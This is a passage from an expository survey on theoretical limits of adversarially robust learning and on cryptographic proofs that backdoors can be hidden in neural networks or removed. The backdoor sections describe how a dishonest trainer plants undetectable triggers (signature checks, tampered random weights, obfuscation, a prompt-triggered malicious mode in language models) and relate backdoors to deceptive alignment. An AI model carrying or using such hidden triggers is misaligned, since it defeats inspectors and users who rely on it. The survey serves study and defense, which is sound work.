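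No algorithm can do much better, even with unlimited computing time. With few examples, the learner's best estimate of a center has coordinates smaller than e. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, which makes the classes look alike to the learner. The expected error under attack stays close to one half until the number of examples, m, reaches about e²√n/log n. For MNIST, √n is 28, but the constants are unspecified, so the bound gives only the rate at which the required number of examples grows.

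Robust learning on MNIST may not need these extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or +1. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust learning. MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, and in experiments a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number needed for robust learning. It made no noticeable difference on the color photographs of CIFAR-10.

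The two collections also differed in robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest known attack within the budget. In 2018 it was around 90% for MNIST and 47% for CIFAR-10, where the same network had 87% accuracy without an attack. The network's accuracy under attack was about 50 points higher on its CIFAR-10 training images than on new ones.

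The extra data needed is usually moderate if computing time is unlimited. Bubeck and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper on computational constraints that when a known list of N classifiers contains a robust one, on the order of log N examples are enough to pick out one that is nearly as robust. For a list of 2ⁿ classifiers, that is about n examples, or 784 if n is the number of pixels in an MNIST image. But the method has to compare every classifier on the list, and 2⁷⁸⁴ has 237 digits.

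### The 2026 bounds for classes of finite VC dimension

The VC dimension, v, of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For hyperplanes in 784 dimensions, it is 785.

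If the class contains a perfect classifier, ordinary learning to an error rate r takes on the order of v/r examples. If it doesn't, getting within r of the best classifier's error rate takes on the order of v/r² examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that the same rates hold for robust learning against any set of changes the attacker may make, as long as the learner knows that set. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had independently proved the v/r rate slightly earlier. The previous bound grew exponentially with v. For flat cuts through 784 dimensions and r = 1%, the two rates come to 78,500 and 7.85 million examples, up to constant factors.

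This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. The VC rates are for the hardest distribution of inputs, whereas the two Gaussian clouds are unusually easy to learn without an attacker. Learning them robustly raises the number of examples needed from one to roughly √n, which is still well below n.

Both 2026 methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier is trained robustly, so that it labels its own training examples correctly under every permitted change. A single such classifier can still fail badly, because almost every new input may have some permitted change that makes it misclassify. The vote fails only if at least half the classifiers are wrong on the same changed input.

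Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this idea into a short counting proof for the case where the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. They train a classifier on every subset of the m examples. Suppose that, for q of the examples, the vote misclassifies some permitted change of the example when it is left out of training. Then at least a sixteenth of all subsets must give classifiers that misclassify a fifth or more of these q changed examples. The VC dimension limits the number of possible error patterns, so many of these subsets must share the same pattern. But a classifier never errs on an example it trained on, so those subsets must all omit every example that the pattern gets wrong. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets can omit them all. These counts are compatible only if q is at most 60v, however large m is.

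The rates concern samples, not running time. MNIST's 60,000 training pictures have 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so nobody can run the full version. Sampling the subsets at random requires far fewer classifiers, on the order of the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. It is about v for flat cuts, but in the worst case it is 2^(v+1) − 1, or 2,047 for v = 10. Montasser proved that if the learner can use the class only through robust training, some classes need that many rounds of it, however much data the learner has.

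Even one round may take a lot of computation, because both papers assume a ready-made routine for robust training that finds the classifier with the fewest errors under attack. Montasser's method is efficient only if that routine is. Adversarial training, the usual practical method, trains a network on altered inputs and only approximates that routine.

### Extra parameters

Fitting m labels normally takes about m adjustable parameters, one per label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n times as many, where n is the dimension of the inputs. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. When inputs have a typical length of about 1, a model with p parameters whose training error on noisy labels is below the noise level must have an L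 of at least order √(mn/p), up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. Suppose the labels are random +1s and −1s. A function with a small L stays close to its average almost everywhere in a high-dimensional space, so either the region where it is near +1 or the region where it is near −1 has probability at most about exp(−n/L²). The chance that a given function fits all m examples is then at most about exp(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about mn/L². This bound is nearly optimal, because a sum of m bumps, one around each training example, fits any labels smoothly with m(n + 1) parameters.

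For MNIST, mn is 60,000 × 784, or 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Using an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they arrive at roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative.

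Their forecast for ImageNet shows how much depends on the effective dimension. They suggested that good robust models for its 14 million pictures would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks that people had trained robustly on it had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, and 14 million times 40 is only 560 million. (They add that the scale of the data matters too, which could push the figure back up.)

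The law also requires the model's weights to be of reasonable size. Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this condition for two-layer networks with the common piecewise-linear designs, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) obtains a similar requirement of order mn for classifiers, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to training examples that depend on one another.

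The concentration assumption is harder to drop from the law of robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other data, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant L for general bounded data is only of order m^(1/n), where m is the number of training examples and n is the dimension of the data. For MNIST, m^(1/n) is 1.01, which hardly restricts L.

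The law sets a minimum number of parameters for fitting the training data smoothly, which is one way to pursue robustness. Having that many parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit, and a smooth fit doesn't guarantee robust accuracy on new inputs.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner finds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but seems to take an impractical amount of computing to learn robustly. Their proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which use averages over the data, such as the average brightness of pictures labeled "3", instead of individual examples. Each average comes with a small error. Most standard learning methods work this way, including gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks. One exception is nearest-neighbor classification, which copies the label of the closest training example.

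In the task, inputs look like standard normal noise in all but a few hidden directions. Along each hidden direction, the two classes cluster around alternating values. Bubeck and colleagues weight the clusters so that their mean, variance and many higher moments match those of normal noise. Anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly, but almost any query gets the answer that pure noise would give. Each input also includes one extra number that differs slightly between the classes. A linear rule can use this number to classify without error, but an attacker can erase the difference with a tiny change.

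About n examples contain enough information to learn the task robustly, but any statistical-query algorithm needs at least 2^(n^c) queries, for some constant c above zero. The proof doesn't specify c, so we can't calculate the minimum for MNIST's 784 pixels. It would be 2²⁸, or about 270 million queries, if c were 1/2, but about four if c were 1/10.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all polynomial-time learners under a hardness assumption. Their classifier must distinguish truly random bit strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings, so the two classes lie far apart, and a robust classifier can withstand changes comparable in size to the inputs. The generator uses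 the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can run the robust classifier efficiently, but an efficient algorithm that learned a robust classifier without them would show that a standard cryptographic assumption is false. With an ordinary generator, which has no such secret, a robust classifier still exists, but nobody can run it efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues later used cryptography to build backdoored models that pass for robust classifiers.

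Computational hardness can hinder attackers as well as learners. Garg and colleagues' signature-checking classifier resists efficient attackers. They also proved that, conversely, if efficient attackers do much worse than unlimited ones on some task, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, must contain problems that are hard on average.

### What data, computing power and better algorithms could change

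If the distance between the classes is within the attacker's perturbation budget, no training method can make a classifier robust. Robustness then requires changing the task, either by assuming a smaller budget or by using inputs that better separate the classes.

More data would close the gap that Schmidt and colleagues found, but more computing power wouldn't, because their lower bound holds even for learners with unlimited time. Knowledge of the data can also close it, as rounding does for black-and-white pictures. But extra data raises the number of parameters required. With 28 times as many MNIST pictures, mn would grow from 47 million to 1.3 billion, which would take more hardware. Bubeck and Sellke prove that training a small network to imitate a large one reduces the requirement by at most a logarithmic factor. Stopping the training before the model fits the noise does avoid the requirement,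 and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped.

Better algorithms have already removed one obstacle. For some classes of VC dimension 1, no method that picks a single classifier from the class can learn robustly, but voting among several classifiers can. A better algorithm for the cryptographic task would have to break the cryptographic assumption, and more examples wouldn't help. An algorithm that doesn't rely on statistical queries might succeed on the comb-like task, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every efficient method. They think the most important open question about their explanation is whether natural data pose a similar problem.

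More than one of these explanations could account for the low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network fitted its training pictures even under attack, so it had enough parameters to do that. It may have failed on new pictures because it had too little data, or because the task is computationally hard, which could also lead a learner to memorize its training set and fail elsewhere. Adding data helps to separate these two possibilities. Schmidt and colleagues did this with SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 training pictures of house numbers. As they added data, accuracy without an attack leveled off well before robust accuracy did, which suggests that too little data was the problem, at least for those pictures.

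## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient inspection reveals. A customer who orders a robust classifier may therefore be unable to tell it from one that only looks robust, even if a robust classifier exists and the company has enough data and computing power to train it. Their proofs apply only when the inspector never looks inside the model or when the model is of a very simple kind. Later proofs cover deeper networks, but only ones built in unusual ways.

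### The trainer, the key and the inspector

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one takes training data and random numbers and returns a classifier. The dishonest one returns a classifier and a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can flip the label that classifier gives an input by perturbing the input within a stated limit.

An inspector receives one model and has to decide which procedure produced it. The inspector's advantage is the probability of answering "backdoored" when the model is backdoored, minus the probability of answering the same when it is clean. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an infallible test. A backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time inspector has a negligible advantage, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. The trainer can raise n to make the backdoor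 harder to find.

A white-box inspector sees both the weights and the training data. Besides black-box and white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker kind, for inspectors who see only averages over the data. The bank that checks its loan program's accuracy is one such inspector.

Because inspectors can measure accuracy, an undetectably backdoored model must be about as accurate as a clean one. The definition also makes undetectability relative to a particular honest training procedure, so the same weights could be undetectable among models from one procedure but easy to detect among models from another.

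### A signature check inside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that uses a checksum. The trainer divides the numbers in an input into, say, 100 groups and secretly chooses "even" or "odd" for each group. The model counts the positive numbers in each group, and if all 100 counts match the pattern, it overrides its normal answer. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing at most 100 signs. But anyone who reads the model's code or sees enough triggering inputs can find the pattern.

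A digital signature removes part of this weakness. Signature schemes use a private key to produce signatures and a public key to check them. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so no efficient black-box test can tell them apart. The construction works for any model and doesn't require the training data. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all of cryptography depends on this assumption.

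The signature also stops other people from reusing the trigger on new inputs, because each signature is valid for only one message. Someone who has seen thousands of triggering inputs still can't produce a new one. Snoogle's customers, for example, couldn't start selling loan approvals themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Because a model may also have ordinary adversarial examples that anybody can find, their definition requires only that seeing triggering inputs doesn't make it easier to produce new ones.

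An inspector who has the weights can't trigger the backdoor either, because the model contains only the public key, but may well notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can perform this check. The check might go unnoticed in a large model, but they don't prove that it would.

The input also needs enough room for a signature, and one common type is 512 bits long. A picture made of 150,528 numbers could carry one if 512 of them, or 0.3%, changed by at most one step out of 255. The last four digits of a loan amount, however, have only 10,000 combinations, and a bank could try them all, so the loan example is only an illustration. The theorem assumes that inputs are longer than the security parameter.

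### Tampering with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from white-box inspectors, Goldwasser and colleagues use random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input numbers by random weights, adds them up with a random offset, and takes the cosine of 2π times the result. Training sets only how much each cosine counts in a final sum, leaving the random weights and offsets fixed. The sign of that sum is the label.

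The dishonest trainer changes nothing except the random weights, which have a hidden regularity. For every unit, the weighted sum of the numbers in the key comes to almost exactly a half-turn plus some whole number of turns. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Every term in the final sum changes sign, so the label flips, whatever training did to the final layer. (The proof assumes that the sum is never too close to zero.)

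The weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, so they are called "Gaussian pancakes". In all other directions they are ordinary normal draws. Distinguishing them from ordinary weights is a form of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. An efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the distance from the origin to the nearest other grid point, given only a skewed description of the grid. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible in high dimensions.

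The honest and dishonest training procedures differ only in how they choose the random weights. So anyone who could tell the finished models apart could also tell the two kinds of weights apart, by running the training on them and inspecting the resulting models. This remains true even if the trainer publishes all the random numbers.

The trigger can be confined to a few of the input's numbers, but the proof then relies on the hardness of a lattice problem with only about that many dimensions. A trigger that changes 388 of the 150,528 numbers in a picture gives a lattice of about 388 dimensions, while one that changes 20 gives about 20, few enough that the problem is easy to solve.

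A similar backdoor works for a network of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network compares the average output of its units with a threshold. In the backdoored version, the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves few of the input's numbers. Moving an input in that direction raises the average above the threshold, so the trigger can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. Finding the secret direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction of unusually high variance that involves few variables.

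In both networks, triggering the backdoor means adding the same secret list of numbers, or a multiple of it, to the input. Anyone who sees one input before and after this change can compute the difference and reuse it on other inputs, so these backdoors lack the protection that signatures give.

### What an outsider can do without the key

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the CLWE backdoor gives its owner less power than an outsider can get without the key. They credit this to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and omit the argument, but a rough calculation supports the claim.

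For two inputs a distance t apart, the correlation between their cosines, averaged over the random weights, is exp(−2π²t²). This is already under 1% at a distance of ½, and below 10⁻³⁴ at a distance of 2, the minimum length of the key. A random step as long as the key therefore leaves the cosines practically unrelated to the original ones. The new label is close to a coin toss, so an outsider who tries a handful of random steps will probably change it.

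The outsider's attack must work just as well on clean models of this kind. If it worked only on backdoored models, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the hardness assumption rules out.

The ReLU network has a similar flaw. With ordinary random weights, the average output of its units is nearly proportional to the length of the input, so anyone can raise that average by scaling up the input. Suppose inputs have length 1, the variance along the secret direction is twice the normal value, and the budget is 1, about the smallest for which the proof works. Adding the key raises the average from 0.40 to about 0.69, while doubling the input raises it to about 0.80.

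These calculations mean that the key gives its holder little advantage in the two networks for which Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability, though the proofs still hold. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, nobody without the private key can efficiently find any adversarial example in the backdoored model if the original model is robust.

### Scrambling the whole network

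Anyone who reads the model can see the signature check, so an attacker might try to hide it by scrambling the model until nobody can understand it, which cryptographers call obfuscation. One form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. This guarantee isn't enough by itself to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program and a clean one give different outputs on inputs that trigger the backdoor.

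*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed. The backdoor activates only for inputs that contain a suitable seed. To check a seed, the program runs the generator on it and compares the result with a stored string that the trainer produced from a secret seed.

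Suppose instead that the stored string were truly random. A generator that expands 128 bits to 256 has only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no seed would produce the stored one. No input could then trigger the backdoor, and the program would behave exactly like a clean one. Obfuscation would make these two programs indistinguishable. Since no efficient test can tell a random string from a generated one, the program with the working backdoor must also be indistinguishable from the clean program.

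Obfuscation works on Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logical operations. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore convert a trained neural network into a circuit, obfuscate it, and convert the result back into a neural network. This works for any training method, provided the trained network's output doesn't change too sharply with its input. If the circuit also checks a signature, the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could have both properties.

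Whether this procedure is natural is debatable, because the honest trainer must obfuscate the network too. An obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary ones, and a bank could refuse to accept it. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But known obfuscation methods are far too slow for companies to use. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls indistinguishability obfuscation impractical.

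Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the construction to language models. The released program contains both a normal model and a malicious one, and a secret message in the prompt switches from the first to the second. Text has no insignificant last digits that could hide the message, so the theorem assumes there is a way to conceal it in ordinary wording. They illustrate the idea with a pattern of deliberate typing errors but leave a real method to others. They also leave open how to stop people from reusing the trigger in a language model.

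### Why tests can't certify robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors limit efficient tests for robustness to adversarial examples. If a training procedure that always produces perfectly robust classifiers has an undetectable backdoor, the dishonest version of the procedure produces classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example. An efficient test that certifies 99% of the robust classifiers must then certify very nearly 99% of the backdoored ones too. An efficient test that never certifies a fragile classifier must therefore reject almost all the robust ones.

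The signature backdoor works with every training procedure. So if one-way functions exist and the perturbation budget leaves room for a signature, no efficient black-box test, which can only query the classifier, can certify that a classifier is robust, however it was trained. Measuring robust accuracy with the strongest known attacks would not reveal the backdoor, because none of those attacks can forge a signature.

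White-box tests face the same obstacle only when the training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and some procedures can't have one. A linear classifier, for instance, labels inputs by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Its weights give the exact distance from any input to the boundary, so an inspector can calculate whether a change within the budget could alter the label. If a trainer added a signature check, the classifier would no longer be linear, and the inspector would see that.

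The construction by Kalavasis and colleagues is a good example of the white-box obstacle, unlike the random-feature networks of 2022, whose clean versions aren't robust against changes as large as the trigger. If a robust network goes through their honest procedure, no efficient test can certify the obfuscated result as robust, even with all its weights. The obstacle thus depends on how the trainer presents the classifier, and a customer can avoid it by insisting on a form whose robustness is easy to check. The construction doesn't show whether accurate classifiers for photographs can take such a form.

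### A hidden coincidence in a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a different kind of result, for networks with many layers. The first layer compresses n input numbers to m outputs, and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and stay fixed during training. The later layers can learn freely as long as they keep nearby points fairly close together and distant points fairly far apart. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel values.

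The key is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost exactly to zero. Adding it to an input barely changes the first layer's output, so the final output barely changes either. Multiples of the key work nearly as well, which allows changes large enough to see. The backdoor therefore makes distant inputs produce nearly the same output, unlike the backdoors of 2022, which change the output for nearby inputs. For example, a program that searches for copies of a picture by comparing network outputs could report a match between two visibly different pictures.

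When n = 10,000 and m = 100, a list of +1s and −1s chosen without looking at the weights typically gives first-layer outputs of about 100 in size. The best known efficient method for choosing the signs reduces this to roughly 10. Under a standard assumption about lattices, no efficient method can get all the outputs much below 1. But the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists allow about 100 binary choices for each of the 100 outputs, and the best lists bring every output down to around 10⁻²⁸. A trainer can obtain one of these lists by choosing it before choosing the weights.

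The trainer's advantage depends on restricting inputs to whole numbers. The first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, so if inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could use ordinary algebra to quickly find input changes that the layer maps exactly to zero.

A first layer built around a secret list has a slightly different distribution from an honest one. Some random layers have more lists that work this well than others, and the dishonest procedure produces each layer with probability proportional to its number of such lists. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from layer to layer when n is much larger than m, so the total variation distance between the honest and dishonest models is small. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it limits the advantage of every possible test.

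The cap is of order √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors, or about 0.1 when n/m = 100. With a cap of 0.1, an inspector judging a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored would be right at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The logarithmic factor could roughly double the cap, and the theorem doesn't specify its constants.

Even an inspector with unlimited time can't detect such a backdoor, because layers that nobody tampered with have such lists too. The inspector could find a list by trying every possible one, but this wouldn't show that anybody had planted it.

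A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the bound is nearly exact. Their test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example above, this sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest layer and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, each with a standard deviation of about 1,400. On one model, the test has an advantage of only about 0.03. But if a company backdoored 800 such models independently, the combined difference would be about two standard deviations. If every efficient test had only a negligible advantage, an inspector using such tests would have almost no evidence even from a large collection of models.

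Bogdanov and colleagues also prove how much advantage the key gives, which the 2022 work didn't do. They define a backdoor's strength as the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between the model's outputs for two different inputs, divided by the smallest distance the key holder can achieve. A strength of 1 or less means the key gives no advantage. The strength they guarantee grows like 2^(n/m), which is about 10³⁰ when n/m = 100, but other factors reduce it. With n = 10,000 inputs, m = 100 outputs and no later layers, about 10²⁷ remains if we ignore the unspecified constants.

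Depth reduces the guaranteed strength further. The later layers use leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and shrink negative ones, commonly to a hundredth of their size. Each such layer can weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100. In the same example, the guaranteed strength is about 10⁷ with ten layers and less than 1 with fourteen. The real strength may well be greater, since this is only a lower bound.

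The same construction also lets a developer who keeps the key prove later that they trained the model. They do this by showing two very different inputs that give almost the same output, which anyone can check with two queries.

### Who chooses the random numbers, and what a clean model looks like

The random-feature backdoors and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues work only if the trainer controls the random numbers. These numbers remain in the finished model as its first-layer weights, so a bank that supplied them could detect a substitution by comparing its numbers with those weights. If neither side trusts the other to choose the numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

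This precaution doesn't stop the signature backdoor or the obfuscated one, because the trainer can add either to a model after training it honestly. The bank would need proof that the trainer carried out the whole procedure correctly, including any obfuscation.

None of these white-box proofs covers an ordinary deep network in which training has adjusted every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the 2022 constructions use weights from a known random distribution, which gives a natural idea of what a clean model looks like. Nobody knows exactly how clean weights are distributed after ordinary training. This makes it hard to prove that a backdoor is undetectable, but it also leaves an inspector with no reliable standard to compare a model against.

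Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions also exclude many common designs. Standard ReLU units turn all negative values into zero, which merges points that should stay apart. A later layer with fewer outputs than inputs also merges points, so an ordinary classifier that ends in ten labels doesn't qualify. The theorem suits networks that turn a picture into a long list of numbers for another program to use. It also requires strong compression in the first layer, but the network they trained as a demonstration compresses 784 numbers only to 256. For that ratio, √(m/n) is 0.57, which is too large for the proof to give much assurance.

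*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, both from May 2026, extend the cryptographic approach to already trained image classifiers. Their notions of undetectability are weaker than closeness in total variation distance. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also notes that an earlier backdoor for transformers, the networks behind language models, lacks full white-box undetectability, although no efficient search can find its trigger.

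### Whether the hardness assumptions stand

The assumptions differ in how much evidence supports them. The safest is that some one-way function exists, which is all the signature backdoor needs. If none existed, ordinary digital signatures would be insecure too.

The lattice assumptions are more specific, but they have an unusual kind of support. Many cryptographic systems need a problem to be hard for randomly chosen instances, which is a stronger requirement than having some hard instances. For CLWE and the compressing first layer, proofs show that an efficient method for solving random instances would also solve the underlying lattice problems in their hardest cases. These problems are the basis of much post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) treat the assumptions as standard and cite the scrutiny they received when the US standards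 agency NIST chose post-quantum methods.

Some evidence that the CLWE backdoor is hard to detect doesn't depend on lattices. Statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, provably need very many queries to detect hidden layers like those in the Gaussian pancakes. The learning task that Bubeck and colleagues designed to be hard to learn robustly has the same comb-like structure. Goldwasser and colleagues take this evidence as a sign that detection methods based on averages and variances will fail on the backdoor.

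The hardness of sparse PCA rests on a different assumption, the planted clique conjecture. Among 10,000 people, where each pair are friends with probability ½, the largest group of mutual friends will probably have about 20 members. The conjecture is that if someone secretly picks a larger group and makes all its members friends, no efficient algorithm can detect this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here 100. This is an assumption about random instances, and unlike for lattices, no proof links it to the hardest cases. Researchers still rely on it, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* bases its 2026 construction on the hardness of sparse PCA.

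All these assumptions concern what happens as problems grow, so none of them guarantees that a backdoor in a particular model will stay hidden from inspection. A trainer has to choose problem sizes at which the best known algorithms fail, and a better algorithm could expose backdoors in models already in use. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the CLWE construction into working code, which requires choosing specific sizes.

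## Proofs that a backdoor can be recovered or removed

The undetectability proofs concern an inspector who must decide whether a given model contains a backdoor. A defender doesn't always need to know this, because it may be enough to recognize a triggering input when it arrives or to use the model in a way that makes the backdoor harmless. A defender may also have information the inspector lacks, such as general knowledge about the correct answers or examples of inputs that triggered the backdoor.

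### Checking one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes run-time defense as a game. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A triggering input is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class, which must give the wrong label for the triggering input but may differ from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Finally, the defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the triggering input, and must say which pair it received. The defender can read the whole function and run it on random inputs, but has no correct labels.

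If the trigger were not chosen at random, the defender could not win. Suppose each function returns "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a clean function that returns yes only on the trigger, and a backdoored one that returns yes only on some other random input. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because in both it would see a function that returns yes on one random input, together with another random input on which the function returns no.

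The defender trains a new function on random inputs labeled by the suspect function, then compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. A small training sample will probably miss the inputs whose labels the attacker changed, so the new function tends to give the clean answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing time, the method fails with probability of order vε, where v is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker changes, and no other method can do much better. For linear classifiers on 784-dimensional inputs, v is 785. If the attacker changes one input in a million, the defender can use samples of 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1.2%. At one input in a thousand, the samples must shrink to about 200 inputs, and the proof no longer gives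 a guarantee.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, this defense also runs in polynomial time for small enough ε, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

For some classes, defense is much faster than learning. In a decision tree, an input passes through yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds its label. If inputs are random strings of bits, a share 2⁻ᵏ of them reaches any given leaf that is k questions deep. The clean and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each. Since they may disagree on at most a tiny share ε of inputs, at least one of those two leaves must be deep. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf of the clean tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored one. The defender therefore only has to count the questions an input passes through. For trees with 1,000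 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, flagging every input that takes 30 or more questions gives a wrong verdict at most about once in a million times.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the clean function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to turn each input into a random-looking bit. The backdoored program contains a "punctured" key, which produces the same bits for every input except the trigger, and a hard-coded wrong bit for the trigger.

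The clean and backdoored programs look alike because each is indistinguishable from a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct bit. This third program behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. The backdoored program differs from it only in that the attacker has flipped the bit, and no efficient test can detect the flip because the punctured key gives no usable information about the correct bit. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially while the attacker changes the output on just one of 2ⁿ inputs.

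The positive results assume a random trigger, which limits what they cover. Snoogle builds its altered loan applications to carry a signature, so they are not random draws from the bank's usual applications. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and not otherwise. Nothing ensures that the trigger is random there either. They also find defenses based on retraining unsatisfying against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They have more hope for defenses that examine how a model arrives at its answer, such as counting a tree's questions.

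### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can choose the input but not the data distribution or the correct labels. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for 15% of pairs, scattered at random. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the two results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right more than half the time. A majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right, and we don't need to know which pairs the program gets wrong.

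A similar trick works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct number is close to a linear function of the input and inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get a prediction for an input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, reads the model's predictions at those points, and extends a straight line through them to the input. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. An attacker can't corrupt the model at many such points without lowering its average accuracy. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n. The method also needs no correct data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

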